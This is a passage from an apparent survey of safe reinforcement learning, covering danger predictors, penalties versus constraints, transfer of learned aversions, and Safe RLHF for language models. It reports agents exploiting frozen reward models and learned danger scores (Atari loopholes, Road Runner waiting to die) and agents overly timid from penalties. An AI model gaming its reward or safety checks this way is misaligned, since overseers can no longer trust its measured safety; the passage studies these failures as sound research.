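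Excess caution doesn't correct itself, because the agent avoids the actions that would reveal its mistake. The parcel robot that avoided the polished floor, for example, never found out whether the floor was safe. Suppose an action returns +3 or −1 with equal probability, for an average of 1, and doing nothing returns 0. An agent that trusts its first result will abandon the action half the time and never discover the mistake, while an agent that starts out too optimistic will keep trying the action and soon learn its true value. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, calls this asymmetry the hot stove effect and proves that the resulting bias persists even if the learner still tries the unpromising option, but less often.

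Mani and colleagues then built a version that has to learn the distance to danger. At the end of each episode, the algorithm labels every state with the number of steps left before something unsafe happened. A network learns to predict a probability for each number of steps, up to a fixed horizon. Next to the water, most of the probability falls on one step, while three cells inland it falls on three. The policy receives this prediction as an extra input. The prediction adds no penalty, and the algorithms they tested kept their existing safety limits alongside it.

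The table shows the results for CPO, which Gao and colleagues also tested, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Measure | CPO | CPO with danger information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | Return | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| | Failures during training | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| Driving in traffic | Success rate | 9% | 47% |
| | Total safety cost during training | 2,715 | 1,997 |
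| Reaching a goal among hazards | Return | 6.3 | 11.6 |
| | Safety cost per 100 steps | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Pressing buttons in order | Return | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| | Safety cost per 100 steps | 1.64 | 1.53 |

The three other algorithms in the comparison also improved on average on both measures in every task. Individual runs varied a lot, however. The 47% success rate in driving, for example, has a spread of 34 points. Performance improved more than safety, particularly in the last two tasks, where the safety cost fell by only about 7%. That fits the diagnosis that these agents had been too timid. When the agent saw camera images instead of distance readings, its return in the goal task rose from 2.5 to 8.1 and its safety cost fell from 2.0 to 1.7. The paper reports the fall in cost as 30%, but its own figures give 15%.

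Giving CPO a single number, the chance of something unsafe under its current policy, didn't help, probably because its cost critic already estimates that. Predicting the whole range of distances to danger, in steps, from the experience of many past policies worked best. But measuring danger in steps makes the start of a long one-way track towards a cliff look safe, because the cliff is still far away.

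A designer can also make the penalty itself less discouraging. *RLVP* (2026) proposes checking four things before adding one:

- The penalty applies to a specific action, not to a lack of progress.
- The reward for the outcome remains the main reason to complete the task.
- The agent earns some credit for the compliant alternative.
- The agent can find that alternative early in training and can't easily fake it.

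In its experiments, agents trained with a penalty of this kind took six times fewer destructive actions than agents trained on outcomes alone, and they issued more productive commands. The second result matters because an agent could also avoid destructive actions by doing nothing.

### A shortage of accidents

A danger predictor that learns from an agent's own accidents gets few new examples of accidents once the agent learns to avoid them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) describes this problem for a simulated four-legged robot whose predictor estimates whether the robot will still be upright some steps later. As the policy improves, almost all the new data is safe, so the predictor can overfit to the current stage of training and forget earlier ways of falling.

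Their remedy is a permanent danger buffer, much like Lipton and colleagues' danger list. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) also uses a permanent danger buffer, for the same reason.

A permanent buffer keeps the predictor from forgetting past dangers, but it can't supply new ones. Suppose an agent fell 500 times early in training and each fall added five danger states to the buffer, for a total of 2,500. If half of each batch of 32 comes from the buffer, the predictor trains on each of those states about 6,400 times in a million updates. It may learn to recognise those particular falls instead of falls in general. A robot that has learned to walk faster, or to use a different corridor, can also meet dangers unlike any stored example.

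The buffer also keeps outdated labels, such as those for tilts that the robot has since learned to recover from, which add to the excess caution. By contrast, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) kept only the latest 3,000 labels for its reward predictor, so that new ones would carry enough weight. Mani and colleagues also discard samples from older policies when they train alongside algorithms such as CPO. Discarding old data keeps the rest relevant but risks forgetting rare accidents.

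Too little data about danger can also leave an agent unable to escape it. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) trained a separate safety policy in advance to take over near danger. In its cart-pole experiment, every remaining mistake happened after the safety policy had taken control. The system detected the danger but switched too late for a safety policy that apparently had little practice in those states. Results depended heavily on how the safety policy had been trained. One safety policy made no mistakes in three runs, while the worst made more than 25.

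An agent with perfect memory would still have this problem if it couldn't learn from its own death. Suppose such an agent thinks it equally likely that its world is safe or that each step carries a 1% chance of death. After surviving 100 steps, it should put the probability of the dangerous world at about 27%, and after 500 steps at less than 1%. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI becomes increasingly confident that it is safe whatever the true risk, because the only evidence that could correct this belief is its own death. But if the agent always stays away from a cliff, its belief about the cliff doesn't change, because it gets no new evidence about it. A neural network's estimate for the cliff can drift even when the agent avoids it.

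The best fix is probably to keep the old examples and collect new ones somewhere accidents do no harm. *C-MCTS* (2023) does this by repeatedly testing a safety critic in a detailed simulator. Where the critic underestimates a danger, the agent behaves unsafely, and the next version of the critic trains on the resulting data. This continues until the agent stays within its safety limit. The method doesn't help with dangers that are missing from the simulator.

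### Gaming the danger predictor

An agent can learn to lower its predicted danger by becoming safer or by finding situations where the prediction is too low. Suppose 1,000 routes are equally dangerous, each with a true score of 0.5, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest predicted score will typically be about 0.18. An agent that chooses the route with that score is no safer, because the route only scores lowest because the predictor underestimates its danger the most.

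More training on the same predictor makes this worse, since the agent gets better at finding such mistakes. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies a similar problem for agents that plan with a learned model of the world. It finds that exploitation is inevitable if the agent can choose from a rich enough set of policies. Under a looser definition, some models are safe from it, and according to the paper, small, rare errors are unlikely to matter in practice.

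Increasing the penalty doesn't help if the predictor misses the danger altogether. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions. The safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the unsafe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The designer allows no cost, but the training data contained no unsafe events, so the learned model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. The algorithm keeps raising the penalty weight μ in response to the real violations, but the agent's score for the unsafe action is 1 − μ × 0, which equals 1 however large μ gets.

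The clearest documented case in games involves a learned reward instead of a learned danger score. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained a reward model on comparisons between pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. In most of their experiments, a program used the game's real score to choose the better clip. The agent received only the learned reward. As the agent trained, the program kept comparing new clips of its behaviour, and the reward model kept learning from those comparisons.

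The researchers then froze a reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In three of the nine games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the agent found loopholes that raised its predicted reward while its real score collapsed. One cause was that the reward model was imprecise about when a reward occurred.

The same mechanism applies when an agent minimises a danger score instead of maximising a reward, so there is little reason to expect danger predictors to avoid the problem. A closer example is the Road Runner agent that waited to die in a corner its blocker didn't recognise.

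Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently gamed the reward model only when it was frozen. When labelling continued, clips of the exploit soon entered the training data and the loophole closed. Continued labelling is the best-tested response to this problem, but it is less reassuring for a danger predictor, where a loophole may be discovered only through an accident rather than a bad score in an Atari game.

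Uncertainty estimates can catch some loopholes earlier. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) examined an agent that gamed a learned reward in the shooting game Beam Rider. The agent darted left and right between two lines of enemy fire, which kept it alive for a very long time. The paper's method evaluates a policy under many plausible reward functions, and it correctly rated this policy below one trained on the real score. Ju and colleagues apply a similar idea to predicting danger by training several predictors and giving more weight to the most pessimistic one.

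Even a check that the agent has met its safety limit may be misleading. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that meeting a cost limit inside a learned model doesn't prove that the model predicted the real cost correctly. It distinguishes such prediction errors from harms the designer never specified, because a better model would fix only the prediction errors.

### A penalty is a price

These failures happen because a penalty only subtracts from the agent's reward and doesn't forbid dangerous actions. The agent can avoid the penalty by ending the episode or never setting out, and the penalty is too small if the predictor has forgotten a danger or contains a loophole. Even with an accurate predictor and no early exit, a large enough reward will outweigh the penalty. In the Adventure Seeker example, the penalty for stepping into a state with a fear score of 0.8 was 32 points, so a one-off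 reward of 33 for going there would have made the step worthwhile.

This happened in Ibarz and colleagues' version of Seaquest. The agent received a small penalty when a game ended, but it could keep shooting enemies for longer if it didn't come up for air, so it never learned to surface.

The penalty thresholds of Thomas and colleagues and of Massiani and colleagues rule out such trades only because they assume a known maximum reward. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) notes that if reward has no upper limit, no penalty guarantees obedience. Its agent therefore learns two value functions, one for reward and one for rule violations. It keeps only the actions with the best value for violations, then chooses among them by reward. No amount of reward can then outweigh a violation that the agent expects. The drawback is that even a tiny difference in expected violations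 overrides any difference in reward. If one action has an estimated 1.0% risk of a violation and another has 1.1%, the agent must choose the first, even if that action is useless and the difference is noise.

A constraint with a stated limit is less extreme. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers should use one whenever a requirement is non-negotiable, and give a simple problem that no penalty can solve. In it, an algorithm must choose an angle x between 0° and 90° that minimises the loss, cos x, while keeping sin x, which can stand for risk, at or below 0.5. The best choice is 30°.

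| Angle | Loss | Risk | Loss + 0.9 × risk | Loss + 1.1 × risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 × 0 + 1.00 = 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.32 | 1.42 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

Any weight below 1, such as 0.9, puts the lowest total at 90°, which ignores the limit. Any weight above 1, such as 1.1, puts it at 0°, which is needlessly cautious, so no weight selects 30°. A Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight during training, found the correct angle at every limit tested. It needed damping because the plain version doesn't converge on this problem.

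They also trained a classifier that had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. None of the 20 fixed weights they tried, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within one percentage point of that target, while the Lagrangian method did so with 15 of 20 step sizes. At the target, the Lagrangian method's classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the nearest fixed weight. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, but each attempt requires a full training run.

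Relaxing a requirement is also easier to notice when the requirement is written as a limit. Lowering a penalty weight can look like routine tuning, but raising a limit on falls from zero to five is a visible change that someone has to justify. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) uses limits of this kind, requiring that its robot's probability of falling be 0 and that its hip joints turn more slowly than 2 radians per second.

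A constraint corrects the size of the penalty, but it still depends on measuring the danger. In the two-action example above, the agent still chose the unsafe action even though the limit was zero and the penalty weight never stopped growing. Ramirez and colleagues add that a model can meet a limit on its training data and violate it on new data, and that a fixed penalty offers no better protection against this.

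## Do learned aversions carry over to unseen environments?

A parcel robot that has learned to avoid one staircase may later have to work in another building. Researchers call the difference between the two settings a distribution shift, and how hard it is for the robot to handle depends on what has changed.

- The new building may have the same kind of staircase in a different place. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested new layouts of this sort in two simple games.
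- The staircases may look the same, but the robot has a new task or moves differently, perhaps because the floor is smoother. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, and Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, tested changes of this sort.
- The building may have an escalator, which the robot has never met. None of these three teams tested a new kind of danger, and the closest experiment comes from SAGE, the driving system of Hu and colleagues.

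### New layouts of the same game

Kenton and colleagues trained their agents in simulation, where accidents do no harm. Each agent then had one attempt at each unseen level, with no further learning. These levels had the same rules and dangers as the training levels and differed only in their starting arrangement.

Kenton and colleagues' first game was a 5 × 5 grid with one lava square and one goal. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for stepping into the lava, and 0 if it ran out of time after 50 moves. They treated running out of time as an acceptable failure and stepping into the lava as a catastrophe.

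After training on 1,000 grids, a plain DQN still stepped into lava on grids it hadn't seen. Ignoring walls, an agent, a lava square and a goal can be placed on 25 squares in 13,800 ways, so the training grids covered about 7% of layouts, but the rule "don't step onto the red square" holds in all of them. In one version the agent saw the whole map, and in another it uncovered the map as it moved, with a view of 3 × 3 squares. Seeing the whole map helped agents find the goal but made little difference to the number of catastrophes, so hidden information doesn't explain the deaths either.

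Two changes reduced the deaths, even with very few training grids. One was to average the action values of nine DQNs that had started from different random weights. In an example from the paper, one of the nine would have walked left into the lava on its own, but the average favoured a safe move. If each network independently chose the fatal move 10% of the time, a majority of nine would choose it less than 0.1% of the time. (Networks that have trained on the same grids share some of their errors, so the real benefit is smaller.)

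The other change was a blocker, trained on every state and action seen in training to predict whether a catastrophe would follow. On an unseen grid, it checked the DQN's actions from highest-rated to lowest until one passed. If none passed, the episode ended. With more than 100 training grids, the DQN with a blocker died less often than the plain DQN but also solved fewer grids, possibly because the blocker rejected safe actions.

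#### Why CoinRun was harder

The second game was CoinRun, in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin on the right. Kenton and colleagues simplified it so that lava was the only obstacle. They trained five PPO agents for each training set of 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels, then combined the five either by majority vote or by averaging their preferences among actions. Neither method significantly reduced lava deaths compared with a single agent, though there was a slight improvement with 10 training levels.

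They suspect that the timing of the deaths explains the difference between the games. On the grid, the agent dies exactly one step after the wrong move. In CoinRun, the wrong move is a jump from solid ground. The agent lands in the lava a few steps later and cannot save itself in mid-air.

The rewards also differed, which may have mattered as much. On the grid, an agent that did nothing got 0, so a risky move was worth making only if it was more likely to end at the goal than in the lava. In CoinRun, the reward was 5 for reaching the coin and −5 for either falling into the lava or running out of time. Without discounting, an agent with a 10% chance of clearing the lava and reaching the coin should still jump, because it expects −4 from jumping and −5 from waiting. (If the "decay rate" of 0.999 in the paper's settings is a discount factor, the delayed penalty for waiting shrinks, and the agent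 needs about a 32% chance of success to justify jumping.) Kenton and colleagues considered a timeout acceptable and a lava death unacceptable, but the reward penalised both equally, so these agents had less aversion to carry over. Repeating the test with no penalty for running out of time would show how much this contributed.

Kenton and colleagues then tried using the five agents to call for help. They computed

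U = αμ + βσ,

where μ is the average of the five agents' value estimates for the current state, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are weights. A low average suggests that things are going badly, and a large spread suggests an unfamiliar situation. On 1,000 unseen levels, including the spread made it easier to predict a death on the next step for agents that had trained on 10 levels. It helped less for agents that had trained on more levels, and less for predicting a death within ten steps, which was much harder in general.

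This is a problem for the proposed use, because one step before a lava death the agent is already in the air and a person who answers the call can't help. A useful warning would have to come before the agent jumps, when the predictions were weaker. Lipton and colleagues' Cart-Pole agents had the same problem when their fear radius was too short.

Kenton and colleagues cite intrinsic fear as related work but didn't test it. A fear model with a radius of ten steps would label both the take-off and the fall as dangerous, so it might suit CoinRun better than a blocker that recognises only the last step. But it would still have to score unseen levels correctly, and Lipton and colleagues' error bound doesn't cover this case because it assumes training examples from the states the final policy visits.

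#### Safe in training for the wrong reason

An agent can avoid every lava pit in training without learning anything general about lava. *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) explains this by comparing the agent to a speed-runner, a player who memorises a level to finish it as fast as possible. A speed-runner doesn't need to look out for hazards because they are always in the same place.

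Bertran and colleagues model a training level as a fixed function from sequences of actions to outcomes, so repeating the same moves on the same level gives the same result. If ten levels have different backgrounds, the agent can recognise each level by its background and learn, for example, to jump after 14 steps on the blue one. They prove that a policy that depends only on the real situation in the game may score lower on the training levels than one that exploits such clues. Training for reward can therefore favour memorisation over caution. The advantage of exploiting them shrinks as the number of levels grows, because the training levels together come to resemble the game as a whole.

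To remedy this, they train several policies on different subsets of the levels and collect experience with a consensus of these policies. A trick that works on one level then gets little support from policies that never trained on that level. In Kenton and colleagues' ensembles, by contrast, every network trained on the same levels and could learn the same tricks.

### New tasks with the same dangers

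Srinivasan and colleagues begin with an easy task in which failures do no harm, then move the agent to a harder one. During the easy task the algorithm trains a safety critic, a danger predictor that estimates the discounted probability of failure:

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ_safe · E[ Q_safe(s′, a′) ].

Here I(s) is 1 if the agent has failed, for example by falling over, and 0 otherwise. With the default settings of γ_safe = 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1, a certain failure six steps away scores 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, and one seven steps away scores about 0.08. The discount factor therefore acts as a fear radius, because the critic rejects actions that lead to certain failure within six steps but allows those that lead to it later.

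On the new task, an agent using SQRL samples several actions, discards those the critic scores above the threshold, and chooses among the rest. If all of them exceed the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest score. The training objective also includes a penalty based on the critic's score, so SQRL combines action filtering with an intrinsic penalty.

Experiments on three simulated tasks compared SQRL with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. The SAC baseline had the same pre-training but no safety critic.

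- In a navigation task with noisy movement, the agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or go the long way round. With SQRL it fell in about 1% of the time while learning.
- A four-legged robot that had learned to run at 0.3 metres per second had to run at 0.4. With SQRL it fell about 5% of the time during learning, and with SAC about three times as often.
- A five-fingered hand had to turn a cube half as far again as in pre-training. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method in the comparison, but SAC was better at the task itself.

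One of the other methods, the closest in this experiment to intrinsic fear, used the safety critic's estimate only as a penalty and did not block any actions. Srinivasan and colleagues report that only SQRL was safe while learning the navigation task. The critic's estimate therefore seems to have protected the agent better when it was used to block actions, which makes sense early in a new task, before a penalty has had time to change the policy.

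The aversion sometimes carried over too strongly. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the safety policy in the cube task as overly cautious. In the running task, the robot earned significantly more reward when the critic kept learning, because the critic's estimates became less pessimistic.

SQRL comes with a proof that the failure probability stays under the threshold, but the proof assumes that the pre-training data cover every state and action in the new task. This assumption excludes most of the problem of unseen environments. The critic also estimates the probability of failure under the pre-training dynamics, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to a version of the running task with 25% more friction on the robot's feet. The SQRL paper reports that the method worked there too, and leaves how the critic should handle unfamiliar inputs to future work.

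### A wider car and a longer pole

Zhang and colleagues tested much larger changes. Their method, CARL, trains an ensemble of world models on many variants of a task, such as driving cars of different widths. The agent doesn't know which variant it is in, so the models' predictions have to reflect that uncertainty. In a new variant, the agent scores each possible plan A by

R(A) − λ · g(A),

where R(A) is the predicted reward and g(A) adds up the estimated risk of catastrophe at each step. The risk at a step is the share of models that consider a catastrophe likely there.

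Suppose a tight turn has a predicted reward of 10 and a wide turn 8. Three of five models predict that the agent will clip the kerb at one point on the tight turn, and one of five predicts this at another point, so g is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. With λ = 5, the tight turn scores 10 − 5 × 0.8 = 6, while the wide turn still scores 8 if no model predicts a collision there. The agent computes this penalty when it plans, so its policy contains no learned aversion that it could forget. CARL then updates its world models as it gathers experience in the new variant.

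The car was between 0.05 and 0.1 wide in training and up to 0.2 wide in the tests. Touching the edge of the road ended the episode. At a width of 0.2, CARL hit the edge significantly less often than the other methods, which each hit it in nearly all ten test episodes. CARL was also the only method to complete the turn. It drove more slowly and took the corner wider, and sometimes it swung out very wide, backed up and finished the turn.

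In a test of balancing a pole on a cart, the training poles had lengths between 0.4 and 0.8, and the test poles were up to 2.5 long. From 1.5 upwards, nearly all methods failed in every episode. CARL earned more reward by delaying failure, but it didn't prevent it. It also used much more of the rail to keep the pole up, which increased the risk of running off the rail, also a catastrophe.

The difference between the two tasks is plausible. A wider car faces the same danger in the same place, and keeping further from the edge helps whatever the car's width. A pole three times as long responds differently to every push, so the agent may have no safe plan even if it predicts the danger correctly.

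Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that replaced the catastrophe term with pessimism about reward, judging each plan by the worse half of its predicted outcomes. This version did much worse on two tasks. When a simulated running robot lost the use of a front foot, the version with the catastrophe term earned about 1,400 points and the pessimistic one about 750. With two balls in a robot hand, the pessimistic version dropped them more often than an agent with no added caution at every ball size, while the version with the catastrophe term dropped them less often. A separate danger signal was more useful in these tasks than general pessimism. However, the version with the catastrophe term earned slightly less reward in variants close to those in training, where the extra caution served no purpose.

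### When the robot starts to slide

CARL prepares for change by training on many variants, but an agent can also react to a change when it occurs. *Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a 10 × 10 grid with 16 holes. Each action moved the agent one square at first, then two after the ground became slippery.

The agent had a shield, which uses a world model to predict where each action leads and blocks unsafe ones. If the model is outdated, the shield can let unsafe actions through. For example, when the agent is two squares from a hole, the shield predicts that one move will leave it safely beside the hole, but the agent slides in.

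Fear Field widens the forbidden area around every hole by the size of the latest prediction error. After one slide the error is one square, so the squares directly beside a hole become forbidden. The shield still wrongly predicts that the agent will stop beside the hole, but it now blocks the move because that square is forbidden. Once the model has relearned the dynamics, the extra margin disappears.

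Over 50 trials, the plain agent reached unsafe states 0.77% of the time, the agent with a shield 0.016%, and the agent with the extra margin 0.0018%. In 60% of trials, the agent with the margin never fell, and its falls in the others came from errors in the retrained model. It took longer to find a new route after the ground changed, because the margin blocked its old one. In two trials it never recovered when the ground returned to normal. Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues gave the agent the positions of the holes, so the experiment shows how to adapt a margin around known dangers but gives little evidence about recognising them.

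Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found the same weakness in constrained reinforcement learning. They trained eight algorithms to manage the blood sugar of simulated diabetes patients. The danger is the same for every patient, but each patient's body responds differently. Policies that met their safety limits in training often broke them on unseen patients. Adding a shield that checked actions during use, with a learned model of the dynamics, again partly made up for this failure and improved results across algorithms and patient groups. For two strong algorithms, CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO, the time that blood sugar spent in the target range rose by 13–14%.

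### Fear with an expert on call

The newest large test is SAGE, which Hu and colleagues published in August 2026. SAGE subtracts fear from the values the agent learns and hands control to an expert when fear exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls as roads become less familiar. For example, if it is 0.6 on familiar roads and 0.2 on very unfamiliar ones, a fear of 0.4 brings in the expert only on the very unfamiliar roads. The agent then learns to imitate the expert, giving more weight to actions it estimates are better than its own.

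In one experiment, the agents drove a long simulated route for 1,000 episodes, then another route for 500 more, with different junctions and traffic that included buses and fire engines. After the switch, the success rates of SAC and FNI-RL, the earlier fear-based driving method, clearly fell, and both had more collisions and red-light violations. SAGE's performance fell less and recovered faster. Its average fear rose immediately after the switch and the expert took over more often, but fear and takeovers both declined as training went on.

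The fear signal thus reacted to the change, as intended. But Hu and colleagues had already trained the expert policy on the second route, and as they describe the experiment, only SAGE had access to it, not SAC or FNI-RL. SAGE's smaller loss could come from calling on the expert at the right moments, or simply from having a good expert available. Giving FNI-RL the same expert, or letting the expert take over from SAGE at random moments, would separate these explanations.

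A second experiment used 500 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. Hu and colleagues trained the agents on 400 scenes and held back 100 for testing. They also made an adversarial version of the scenes in which other cars behave dangerously, for example by cutting in. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a collision, averaged over five runs.

| Scenes | SAC | FNI-RL | SAGE |
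| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, training | 18.9% | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| Ordinary, held out | 21.2% | 12.4% | 8.8% |
| Adversarial, training | 39.2% | 24.7% | 9.1% |
| Adversarial, held out | 43.8% | 29.0% | 13.2% |

SAGE had by far the fewest collisions on scenes held out from training, and both fear-based methods kept most of their advantage over SAC. But fear didn't make the agents' safety carry over any better. All three methods had between four and five more collisions per hundred episodes on held-out adversarial scenes than on adversarial training scenes. On ordinary scenes, SAGE's collision rate nearly doubled from training to held-out scenes, while SAC's rose by about an eighth. SAGE does better on new scenes because it learned to drive more safely in training. The held-out scenes also come from the same recordings as the training scenes, so they test how well safety carries over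 to new layouts.

The expert also makes these results harder to interpret, though less so than on the route task. For the Waymo scenes, the expert was another policy trained by standard reinforcement learning. If it drove no better than the SAC agent in the table, imitation alone can't explain why SAGE had less than a third as many collisions on the held-out adversarial scenes. The expert's own collision rate would largely settle this, but Hu and colleagues don't report it.

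Their tests on a real wheeled robot suggest roughly how much expert help contributes. The robot had to get past fixed and moving obstacles in four set-ups, with 20 trials per method in each. SAC succeeded in 47 of 80 trials and SAGE in all 80. HG-DAgger, which learns from an expert's interventions but has no fear signal, succeeded in 70. Learning from an expert may therefore account for about two-thirds of the improvement over SAC, although HG-DAgger and SAGE differ in other ways too. The robot had practised repeatedly in at least one of these set-ups, so SAGE's perfect score is stronger evidence of adaptation than of transfer to a new environment.

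### Learning to fear the wrong thing

More training levels don't help an agent tell a danger from something harmless that accompanies it in every level. The best-known example involves a goal rather than a danger. Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right.

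They call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. An agent with a misgeneralised goal gets past enemies and obstacles competently but goes to the wrong place. *CoinRun* (2023) trained such an agent on 100,000 levels, far more than Kenton and colleagues used, and it still ran past the coin. It got the coin in 59% of test levels, compared with 56% for a baseline agent, and the paper suggests that even this small advantage may come from having learned to avoid monsters and lava. If so, the aversion carried over even though the goal didn't, presumably because lava looked the same in training and testing while the coin had moved.

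An aversion can go wrong in the same way. Suppose every staircase in the parcel robot's training has yellow tape along the top step. The robot could avoid every fall in training by learning to avoid either drops or yellow tape. In a new building with no tape on the stairs, a robot that had learned to avoid tape would still navigate well, but it would drive over the edge. It would also refuse to cross a harmless strip of tape in front of a lift. A fear model has the same problem, because its labels identify which states came before a fall but not which feature of those states mattered.

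To tell these aversions apart, a tester has to present staircases without tape and tape without staircases. Kenton and colleagues' tests on new layouts don't do this, since the lava was red in both training and testing. The question doesn't arise for Grbic and Risi's instinct networks, because the agent had a dedicated hazard sensor.

Breaking the link in a fraction of the training examples may be enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with the coin placed at random within the last 20% of each level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere in the level. The equivalent for the robot would be to remove the tape from some of its training staircases, but someone would first have to suspect that the robot was relying on the tape. Moving a coin is also easy, while getting varied examples of danger requires either varied accidents or a simulator that can produce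 them.

Aversions are easier to correct than goals in one respect. When the coin and the end of the level are in different places, an agent that can't tell which to seek has to choose between them. But a robot that doesn't know whether to avoid drops or tape can avoid both until a person or further evidence shows which one matters. It loses some useful routes but stays safe. To do this, it must keep track of both explanations, for example with an ensemble whose members rely on different features. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that, because networks that start from different random weights may all learn to rely on the tape if it is easier to see.

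### New kinds of danger

An escalator is a harder test than a staircase without tape, because the training data may contain no escalators. A danger predictor will still give it a score, which may be high if it looks enough like stairs. But no training example will have trained the predictor to score escalators correctly.

A new danger is easier to handle if it leads to a familiar kind of harm. A robot whose world model has learned what makes it tip over might predict that a moving step will tip it over, even if it has never seen an escalator. It would have much more trouble with a wet floor that damages its electronics if no earlier accident involved water. An uncertainty penalty might keep the robot away, but its models might all correctly predict that it can roll across without slipping and all miss the damage, which would keep the penalty low.

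Hu and colleagues' experiment with a hidden pedestrian belongs to the easier group. A pedestrian steps out from in front of a lorry at the roadside into the path of the car. The agent had not met this situation before, but it already had to avoid collisions. A plain DQN variant collided in its first encounters and was still colliding after long training. SAGE also collided early on, so its earlier training had not taught it to fear lorries that might hide someone, but it became steadily safer with the help of an expert that had learned from human drivers.

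The car's sensor measures the distance to the nearest object in each direction, so a fully hidden pedestrian doesn't appear in the agent's state. The lorry is the only advance warning, so the agent has to learn that a large object by the road can mean danger. In this experiment the pedestrian always steps out, so an agent could equally well learn to brake for every parked lorry. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the fear signal may be miscalibrated in highly atypical situations, so that the expert takes over too late or unnecessarily.

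## Do penalties discourage unsafe behaviour in language models?

Language models, like robots and simulated cars, may not carry safe behaviour from training into new settings. Safety training usually teaches them to refuse harmful requests in writing, and developers then connect them to tools that act on the world.

The terms of reinforcement learning carry over fairly directly to language models. The state is the conversation so far. The action is a response or a tool call (a structured command, such as a database query, that other software carries out). The penalty comes from a cost model, which is trained on human judgements to score how harmful a response is, or from a grader, which may be a person, a set of rules or another language model.

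Examples of dangerous behaviour are easier to collect from a language model than from a robot. A language model can write thousands of harmful answers in training without causing the harm they describe, because nobody acts on them. Real tool calls can cause real harm, so experimenters often use mock tools.

### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train an assistant. As in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments, a reward model learns from human comparisons, but here people compare pairs of written responses. The model gives each response a single score, which has to cover both helpfulness and safety. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer, so an annotator who can express only one preference has to decide which matters more.

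In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The crowdworkers labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of responses on each quality. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

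The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R, which predicts that people will prefer response A to response B with probability

σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A response that scores two points higher than another therefore has an 88% chance of being preferred. The cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings in the same way, except that the more harmful response gets the higher score. It also learns from the safety labels, which push the scores of harmful responses above 0 and those of harmless ones below 0. This zero point makes it possible to set a limit, since rankings alone would show only which of two responses is more harmful.

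Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most 0. Dai and colleagues found this too hard to enforce and limited the average instead:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0,

where d is a safety margin that the designer sets. They enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier μ, so the language model in effect maximises R − μC while the algorithm adjusts μ. Suppose a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −2, and a detailed harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2. At μ = 0.5 the harmful answer wins by 2 to 1. At μ = 1 the refusal wins by 2 to 1.

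A set of responses can meet a limit on average cost even if one of them is bad. For example, nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 average −0.8, which satisfies the limit for any margin up to 0.8.

#### What the penalty achieved

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and trained it in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training set. The share of responses to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

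Human judges also found the model more helpful, by a margin that corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B, so it didn't achieve this by refusing everything. But some evaluation prompts came from the same searches that supplied the training prompts, so the test partly measures how the model handles new examples of familiar attacks. Every conversation consisted of a single question and answer, and the model had no tools.

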